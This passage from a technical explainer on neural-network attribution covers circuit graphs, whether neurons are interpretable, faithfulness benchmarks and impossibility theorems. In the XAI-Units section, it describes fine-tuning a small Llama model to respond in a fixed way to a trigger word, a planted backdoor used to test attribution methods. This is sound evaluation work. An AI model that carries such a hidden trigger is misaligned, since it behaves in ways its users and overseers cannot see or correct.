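where zᵢ and dᵢ belong to the query side, z′ⱼ and d′ⱼ to the key side, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Suppose a query latent has activation 2, a key latent has activation 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so that the analyst knows which heads to examine.

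In the multiple-choice example, a few heads carried the information about B. Their attention scores were high because of "correct answer" latents on the text of option B. These heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. To check this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" latents on option B and added them to A or C.

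Kamath and colleagues also revisited a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with the word "Aunt". The first graph had shown only that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text. The new method showed that the heads involved attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they inverted the latents for names of aunts and uncles in those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This required intervening on 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention of all other heads was kept fixed, which suggests that later heads can compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

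The method explains individual attention scores, but a head divides its attention among tokens, so it may attend to one because the others scored low. The analyst has to look for such cases by hand. The method also uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the effects that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and are estimated from gradients, with the weaknesses described above.

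Outside researchers can build similar graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library for models with public weights. The library requires transcoders for the model. Training them takes substantial compute, so most users start with published ones. Users can also make and label the graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents.

### Do neurons deserve the scores after all?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenges that belief. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish the original evidence for superposition but now thinks it was misread.

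Much of that evidence came from the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, where almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses extend a single theme. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

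Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B splits each neuron into two halves, one for positive activations and one for negative, because a negative activation adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says the figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

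Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to a *MIT Technology Review* article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far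 more than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes this test easier than it sounds.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens to read a neuron's output. This method averages gradients over many token positions to identify the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the token "John" in both cases, which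 connects two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't establish how many concepts a neuron contributes across all texts, but the rate within single cases is more useful for attribution because attribution usually scores one output at a time. They also found that changing a fact in the model usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could still interpret a list of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they steered models with single neurons' output vectors about as well as with trained methods.

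The same first-order estimate applies to neurons. For a neuron with activation z, average activation z̄ and output vector w, ablation changes the loss by about −(g·w)(z − z̄). Unlike the contributions of latents, those of neurons add up exactly to the feed-forward layer's output once a constant is included, so a graph of neurons needs no error nodes for those layers. Using neurons also avoids the need to train a transcoder or rely on a replacement model whose mechanisms might differ from the original's.

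The main disadvantage of neurons is their number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The 92.2% figure from Tigges and colleagues also leaves out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

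The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, by comparison, describes a token with 235 latents on average. The models are different, and the transcoder loses more of the original model's behaviour, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is about a thousandfold. Ameisen and colleagues also tried building graphs from strongly active neurons and found them clearly worse than transcoder latents on every quality measure they used, although they did so before newer ways of interpreting a neuron's output were available. Latents are still a good choice for a short explanation of one answer, but an analyst who wants to be sure that a score belongs to the model itself, and not to an approximation of it, can score neurons and ablate the highest-ranked ones directly.

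## How can an attribution be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Nobody can look up the correct scores for a trained network's inputs, so the natural check is to see whether an attribution map highlights what a person would have used. This measures plausibility, the agreement between an explanation and human judgement. Shilpika and colleagues credit ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for language models, with distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness to the model's behaviour.

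People can't reliably judge whether an attribution map is faithful to the model by how plausible it looks. The heatmaps that showed a classifier recognising horses by a source tag were correct, even though they looked wrong. Conversely, a method that only traced the edges in a photograph would outline the horse neatly for any classifier, including one that relied on the tag. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that don't depend on what people expect to see.

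### Removing features in order of score

The most common tests change the input and measure the output. A deletion curve removes features one at a time, highest score first, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Two related measures use a single cut-off of k features:

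comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without its top k features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top k features alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the output depended on the top features. Sufficiency near zero means that those features reproduce the output without the rest.

In this example with invented probabilities, a classifier reads the four-token review "a dreadful tedious film". It gives "negative" a probability of 0.96 if both "dreadful" and "tedious" are present, 0.90 if only one is, and 0.50 if neither is. The other two words have no effect. Ranking A puts "dreadful" and "tedious" first, while ranking B puts "film" between them.

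| Test | Ranking A: dreadful, tedious, film, a | Ranking B: dreadful, film, tedious, a |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | 0.96, 0.90, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Area under it (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Insertion curve | 0.50, 0.90, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.50, 0.90, 0.90, 0.96, 0.96 |
| Area under it (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.06 |
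| Sufficiency, k = 2 (lower is better) | 0 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness separates the rankings clearly because ranking B leaves "tedious" in the text, and one critical word is nearly enough to keep the prediction. Insertion barely separates them because the second critical word can add only 0.06 once the first is in place.

These tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also tests their size. If a is the list of scores and e is a small random change to the input, then

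infidelity = average of (e·a − [f(x) − f(x − e)])².

The first term is the change the scores predict, and the bracket is the actual change. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, the slopes 3 and 1 predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is zero. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the correct contributions are 6 and 5, but they fail the test because multiplying a contribution by a small change in the input doesn't give the resulting change in output. In this form, infidelity favours methods that measure sensitivity.

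### Eleven methods on the same photographs

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues applied such tests to 11 attribution methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026). They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, and scored only images that the networks classified correctly. The table gives the supplement's ImageNet results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-Base, a transformer. IG stands for integrated gradients.

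| Method | What it does | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ViT-Base insertion | ViT-Base deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Takes the slope at the input | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages slopes over noisy copies | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.142 |
| Guided backpropagation | Drops negative slopes at each ReLU | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights a late layer's coarse maps by their gradients | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.138 |
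| IG | Adds up slopes on a straight line from zero | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.404 | 0.143 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | Averages IG over noisy copies | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.493 | 0.150 |
| IG-IDGI | Filters noise from each step of IG | 0.377 | 0.063 | 0.406 | 0.111 |
| Blur IG | Follows a path from blurred to sharp | 0.259 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 0.100 |
| Guided IG | Adapts the path to the size of the slopes | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.390 | 0.068 |
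| Random-direction IG | Follows random paths, as a control | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.169 |
| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.354 | 0.192 |

Insertion and deletion rank methods differently. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first for insertion and last for deletion, while Guided IG ranks first for deletion and seventh for insertion. Kowsar and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM's coarse maps restore the object quickly but include a lot of irrelevant area. Guided backpropagation matches the plain gradient exactly on the transformer, presumably because there are no ReLUs for it to alter.

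The results also depend on the images. On a set of abdominal CT scans, Grad-CAM's insertion score for ResNet-50 was 0.316, the lowest of the 11 methods, compared with 0.533 for IG. An analyst therefore can't choose a method for medical scans based on its results on photographs.

Infidelity hardly separated the methods, ranging from 0.075 to 0.090 on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues had rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which discards most of what infidelity tests, the original sign and size of the scores. They also measured how much each map changes when the input changes slightly. On ResNet-50, Occlusion scored a perfect 0 and SmoothGrad scored 0.773, but a method that returned the same map for every image would also score 0.

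The paper combines six measures into an average rank for each method, but the raw scores are a better guide. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, so the average may count one measurement twice. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 also differs between the main paper (2.67) and the supplement (4.50).

### When the test rewards the wrong thing

Removal tests suffer from missingness bias, because inputs with holes are unfamiliar to the model. Suppose missing words push the invented classifier toward praise, so its probability of "negative" falls to 0.20 instead of 0.50 when both critical words are gone. Ranking A's comprehensiveness then rises from 0.46 to 0.76, with the extra 0.30 due to the blanks' effect on the model. Two methods can also leave different kinds of holes. Deleting thousands of scattered pixels produces a speckled image, while deleting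 one block leaves the rest intact. This difference might explain part of the gap between Guided IG and Grad-CAM on deletion.

Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler test for language models in 2024. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, then keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score and sets it to zero otherwise. The test compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after this thinning. If D is the distance between the two distributions, and D₀ is the distance when every word is zeroed, then

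soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀.

A value of 1 means the thinned text produces the original prediction, and 0 means it does no better than a blank input. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring words usually disappear, and divides the resulting distance by D₀. Higher values are better for both measures.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words per review, while the gradient-based methods they compared against kept 18 to 21. The random scores ranked second of eight on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first and kept 62 words.

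Their correction, published in January 2026, makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. For each method and text, it raises all m scores to a power α chosen so that

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where π is the target share. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, and an uninformative method gives all four 0.8. The first keeps 1.4 words on average and the second keeps 3.2. For a target of one word in four, α is 2 for the first method, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0. For the second, α is about 6.2, and every word gets 0.25. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

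With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models tested, Llama and Mistral. No real method was consistently best. On comprehensiveness, though, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other, and most methods beat random scores only when the share was above one half. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models. The correction doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the test still sets embeddings to zero.

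### Removing features and retraining

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train a network on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced such a test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), in 2019. The analyst replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a neutral value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones didn't. In the original experiments, several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

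The test's main weakness is that it examines a new network, not the one the scores describe. If the original network uses only one of two duplicate columns, retraining without that column does not reduce accuracy, so a correct attribution would fail the test.

The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal an image's class. If a method picks out exactly the pixels of each bird, the new network can learn to recognise bird-shaped holes. Testing 11 methods at five levels of removal requires 55 new networks, even if each is trained only once.

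### Scrambling the network

A score that describes a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. Kowsar and colleagues recount that several widely used methods produced similar-looking maps either way. Guided backpropagation failed, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

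The result made many researchers distrust maps that merely look sharp, but others later disputed how much it proved. In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the experiments, and used simple tasks of their own to show that some of the conclusions could be artefacts. For example, if one object fills most of an image, maps from very different networks may all highlight it.

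Binder and colleagues also argued in 2023 that a faithful map should keep some of its original appearance when the later layers are scrambled, because the earlier layers are intact and channels with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. They showed that uninformative, noise-like maps pass the test easily. Failing badly is a reason to doubt a method, but passing is weak evidence that the method is faithful, and the test is a poor way to rank methods. Measuring effects on the output, as Grundy did with an untrained network in the gene study, is more informative than comparing how maps look.

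### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build the model themselves, so that they know its true predictors in advance. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network followed one simple rule. They measured the squared error between each attribution method's scores and the expected scores. The table gives the average errors over five trials, where 0 is perfect.

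| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | A category changes a feature's weight | A value of zero matters | Logical AND | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
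| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, ordinary regression | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Every method does well on a weighted sum. Gradient times input assigns no attribution to a value of zero, even an informative one such as a heart rate of zero. All three gradient-based methods miss features that cancel each other, because the cancellation flattens the slope inside the network. With trained networks, the error of integrated gradients on the cancellation rule fell to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer slopes are zero.

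KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values estimate the same quantity, but KernelSHAP's error on AND is 35 times as large. Much of that error must come from the approximation, probably because KernelSHAP used too few samples. The expected scores also depend on a choice by Lee and colleagues, who derived them by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. Shapley values split the credit for an interaction among the features involved, so their error on the category rule may reflect a different convention rather than a mistake.

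Planted answers are particularly good at exposing software faults. One network had features that raised every class's logit equally and so could not affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT's error was 62.9, and every other method's was 0. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a widely used attribution library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. After they corrected this, DeepLIFT's error fell to 0.

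For language, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one feature at a time assigned the whole score to the trigger word. Sampled Shapley values assigned it 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. The test suits single removals because the trigger word alone determines the response. They suggest that integrated gradients did badly because no real text lies between two tokens. In the less reliable version, no method assigned more than 8% to the trigger word, so the model may not have followed the planted rule closely enough to test the methods.

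The same doubt arises with trained image models. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common. The three methods tested assigned 94% to 96% of the score to the object for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a transformer. The transformer may have used the background, or the methods may have misattributed its output. When certain objects appeared more often with certain backgrounds, the object's share for the convolutional network fell to between 50% and 53%. A faithful method should show such a drop if the network has learned to use the background.

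### Why methods disagree

Attribution methods can disagree widely. In the trigger-word results, one respected method put 100% of the score on a word and another put 4% on the same word. Koenen and Wright tested methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending, and found that they often chose different features as the most important for the same person. But when they compared scores for one feature across many people, most methods other than plain gradients were highly correlated.

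Different baselines can produce both results. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, the features average 0 and 2, and one person has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.5. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are 1 and 2.5, so x₂ ranks first. With the average as the baseline, they are 1 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. Across people, however, the two scores for x₂ always differ by 2, so they are perfectly correlated. A gradient gives both features a score of 1 for everyone.

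Koenen and Wright therefore sort methods into four groups by the question they answer:

- Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity.
- Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) measure contributions from a reference point built into the method, often zero.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT measure contributions from a baseline that the analyst chooses.
- Methods based on Shapley values compare the output with the average prediction.

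If methods from different groups disagree, that doesn't show that either is wrong, and agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they are right. For example, gradient times input and the simplest version of LRP give identical scores for ReLU networks, so their agreement adds no independent support. In XAI-Units, three gradient-based methods had the same error of 0.175 because they shared a weakness.

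### Training a model to make the test valid

If a model hasn't learned how to respond to missing inputs, developers can train it to do so. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, takes this approach with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Adebayo, who led the 2018 scrambling tests, is one of its authors.

The paper defines a faithful attribution by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it:

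|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance set in advance. The second, validity, requires the change to be of a kind that the model met in training. An ordinary removal test can satisfy the first condition and fail the second, because the scores may correctly predict a meaningless reaction to a blank.

Masking a word meets the validity condition for Steerling-8B because its mask token has a learned meaning. To make internal scores reliable too, the developers built a layer that rewrites the model's final internal vector as a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. They trained the labelled ones on text that an automatic system had annotated with over 33,000 concepts. The step from this vector to the logits is linear, so each logit is a sum of contributions from these parts. If a concept contributes 0.8 to a logit, removing it from the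 sum lowers the logit by exactly 0.8, so ξ is zero.

This exactness covers only the last step, not why earlier layers activated the concept. The concept's label may also be incomplete. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Its score would predict the effect of removing it, but a reader going by the label would misunderstand what the model had used.

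On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a logit. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones by three to one, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could understand. A language model also rated how well each labelled concept matched the words it promotes, with an average of 3.77 out of 5.

The developers' experiments show why validity matters. After the first stage of training, they tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal vectors. The concept appeared more strongly in the text than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 out of 2, against 0.91), but the writing was worse (0.97, against 1.59). Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Training had not included such changes, so the developers added short phases that did. By the end of this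 second stage, the concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

The evidence for Steerling-8B's input scores is weaker. The paper's four interpretability measures all concern the concept layer, so they don't show whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a word. The model computes those scores with integrated gradients, which takes gradients at blends of a baseline, here the mask token, and the real word. Training included masked words and real words, but not the blends. An analyst can avoid this problem by masking words directly, which is a fair test on this model.

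Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Developers who already have a model can get part of the benefit without training a new one. Madsen and colleagues showed in 2024 that masking words during fine-tuning can also make removal tests valid.

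## What can attribution scores provably not tell you?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee correct conclusions about how a model will respond to inputs nobody has tried, even when the scores contain no computational error. People often use attribution scores to draw such conclusions. A loan applicant who sees that existing debt counted heavily against the application will probably conclude that paying some of it off would help. An engineer who sees a near-zero score for a watermark may conclude that the model ignores watermarks.

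### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. In the watermark case, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant when feature j changes by up to δ from its current value. The alternative is that the output varies significantly. The test uses only the attribution scores and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that depends on them.

Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when the model really is flat. Sensitivity is the probability that it declares "varies" when the model does vary. Both are worst-case figures, so they have to hold for every model in the class under consideration. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A biased coin that comes up "varies" 70% of the time, whatever the scores are, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and any other coin also gives two numbers that sum to 1. The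 theorem is that no test based on the scores can guarantee more than a coin does:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

For the loan applicant, the two hypotheses are that the output rises with the feature and that it falls, and the same inequality holds.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The baseline output here is the average E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline data. Linearity here is narrower than the Shapley axiom of the same name. It requires only that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then feature j gets the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

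The proof also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which is true of ReLU networks. And it needs the baseline data to sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, because it changes the model there.

### Why the score can take any value

For a sum of one-feature functions, linearity and completeness leave no freedom at all. The score has to be

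φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline data. The slope at xⱼ doesn't appear in it.

For the single-feature model f(x) = 2x² − x at x = 1, suppose the baseline is 0.866 or −0.866 with equal probability. The output at 1 is 1. The outputs at the two baseline values are 0.634 and 2.366, which average 1.5, so the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The score is negative even though a larger x would raise the output, since the slope at x = 1 is 4x − 1 = 3.

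We can also give the score any value without changing the model near the input. To do this, we change f's output at −0.866 but keep f the same at 0.866 and between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Output at −0.866 | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.366 (the original) | −0.5 | 3 |
| 1.366 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.366 | 0.5 | 3 |
| −18.634 | 10 | 3 |

Models that behave differently can also get the same score. A second model could have the original outputs at both baseline values but stay at exactly 1 between 0.9 and 1.1. It would be flat where the first model is steep, but its score would also be −0.5.

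The inequality follows because a test that uses only the score must treat these two models alike. If it returns "varies" with probability h when the score is −0.5, it is right about the steep model with probability h and about the flat one with probability 1 − h. Its worst-case sensitivity is therefore at most h and its worst-case specificity at most 1 − h, so their sum is at most 1. The proof for models with many features needs more care, but Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea, pairing every model that a test gets right with an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

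The score of −0.5 still correctly gives the average difference in output between x = 1 and the baseline values. A method can do well on removal tests and still fail here, probably because a removal test moves features all the way to a baseline, whereas the applicant and the engineer are asking about other, usually smaller, changes.

Even the original quadratic, which is not contrived in the way the altered models might seem, has a score with the wrong sign for every x between 0.25 and about 1.15, and for every x below about −0.65.

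### Networks trained on real data

Trained networks might behave better than the worst case in a theorem. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, computed SHAP and integrated gradients scores for various features, and compared the scores with how the networks behaved when those features changed. One task was recourse, meaning advice on how to change a decision, which requires determining whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The other was detecting shortcuts, which requires determining whether the output varies with the feature at all.

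A test of this kind needs a cut-off, such as "declare a shortcut if the score exceeds 0.1", and a stricter cut-off raises specificity but lowers sensitivity. Plotting the two against each other for every cut-off gives a curve, which for random guessing is a diagonal line. The results for SHAP and integrated gradients lay near this diagonal. The examples on the paper's poster are recourse on a wine-quality dataset and shortcut detection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

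Accuracy alone would not have shown that the tests did no better than guessing. If 80% of the features are flat, a test that always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time but never finds a shortcut. The tests' accuracy was sometimes above one half for this reason.

These experiments are the strongest reason to take the theorem seriously in practice, since nobody built the networks to defeat the methods. But they cover only two questions, so they don't show that attribution is useless for finding shortcuts in general. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, used heatmaps to find the source tag on the horse photographs, then confirmed that it was a shortcut by cutting it out.

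The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed when the question is local enough. In the quadratic example, the slope of 3 correctly predicts that lowering x slightly from 1 will lower the output. But it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change, because the output starts rising again below x = 0.25 and is back at 1 when x reaches −0.5.

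### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. The applicant might ask whether the decision would change if their debt fell by an amount they could repay this year. A few queries to the model are enough to check this, without an attribution score.

For shortcuts, they give a formula for the number of queries. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect variation of size ε within a distance δ of the input. There is a test that runs the model n times and achieves

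specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Specificity is perfect because a flat model never returns a different output. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bracketed term is 0.9, so 20 queries give a sensitivity of 88% and 50 give 99.5%. Both counts are lower than the roughly 100 queries per feature that Fumagalli and colleagues used to estimate Shapley values.

Answering questions about many features at once takes far more model runs. Trying ten values of one feature takes ten runs, but trying every combination of ten values for six features takes a million. An analyst can avoid this by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed, but will then miss redundant evidence. In the review filter, changing "dreadful" alone doesn't change the output as long as "tedious" is present.

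The guarantee on sensitivity also depends on knowing L, the limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, the output could change sharply between queried inputs, and no finite number of queries would rule that out. Direct querying still has the advantage that any change it finds is a fact about the model, while an attribution score needs interpreting.

### Advice that is both useful and stable

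*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves another limit on recourse. For some continuous models, no attribution method, complete or not, can meet both of two reasonable demands. The scores should be useful for recourse, meaning that whenever a person could get a better decision by changing their features by some feasible amount, the scores point in a direction that achieves this. They should also be robust, meaning that a tiny change in the input never makes them jump.

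Even for a model as simple as f(x) = x², a continuous attribution score can fail to show which way to change the input. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. They must move left if x is below −0.75 and right if x is above 0.75; in between, either direction works. A score whose sign gives the right direction must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction. SmoothGrad's score for this model is 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

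Integrated gradients can point a person in the wrong direction. In an example from Fokkema and colleagues, a person wants to lower the output of the model f(x) = e^(−x²), and the baseline is 0. The score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at the baseline. At x = 2 the score is −0.98, which means "move left" if its sign is read as a direction. But if the person can move by at most 1, going left to x = 1 raises the output about twentyfold, from 0.018 to 0.37, and only moving right lowers it.

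The paper's more practical example is a website that automatically rejects a profile picture if the average brightness of the person is too close to that of the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score, and a version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. Brightening or darkening the whole picture doesn't change the contrast, so none of these maps would have helped the user, who only had to darken the background.

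Counterfactual explanations resolve the conflict between usefulness and robustness by giving up robustness. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would get the desired decision, so it always gives useful advice if any is available. Suppose the model rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. Two people just either side of the centre are almost identical, but they get opposite advice because their nearest accepted inputs are in opposite directions. Fokkema and colleagues think usefulness should take priority when the purpose is recourse. That seems right, because stable advice doesn't help people if following it wouldn't change the decision.

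Fokkema and colleagues warn against assuming that such jumps are rare enough to ignore, since everyone near a jump has a close neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases that could be every user. They suggest listing all the directions that work instead of forcing them into one set of scores. The user with the rejected picture could then see that either a darker or a lighter background would work.

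The conflict also disappears for some simple models. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, each person has exactly one nearest accepted input, and it moves smoothly as the person's features change. A linear credit score meets this condition, but adding one squared term to the score can make the region non-convex.

Robustness here means robustness to small changes in the input. Retraining a model can also change its feature rankings, and Caraker and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and free of ties all at once.

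### What makes a score informative

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes a rich class of models, so one way around it is to know more about the model. If the analyst in the earlier example knew that f was a straight line, the score at x = 1 would equal the line's slope, because the baseline values average zero. A score of −0.5 would then mean that the output falls as x rises.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a general theory for tabular data. They start with all the models a person considers possible. The prediction for one input rules out some of these, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it reduces the number of output combinations that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other inputs. This definition is easy to meet, because learning something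 about a tiny region around the input is enough.

SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can give any outputs on a finite sample of other points and still have the same SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has at most K levels, because such a tree can return at most 2ᴷ different values.

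Gradients follow the same pattern. Adding tiny wiggles to a straight line barely changes its outputs but can give it any slope at a chosen point, so the gradient there is uninformative. Limiting how quickly the slope can change fixes this, but limiting only the slope's size does not. In the quadratic example, the slope at x = 1 is 3 and changes by 4 per unit, so a person who knew both numbers could be sure that the output rises all the way from x = 0.25 to x = 1.75.

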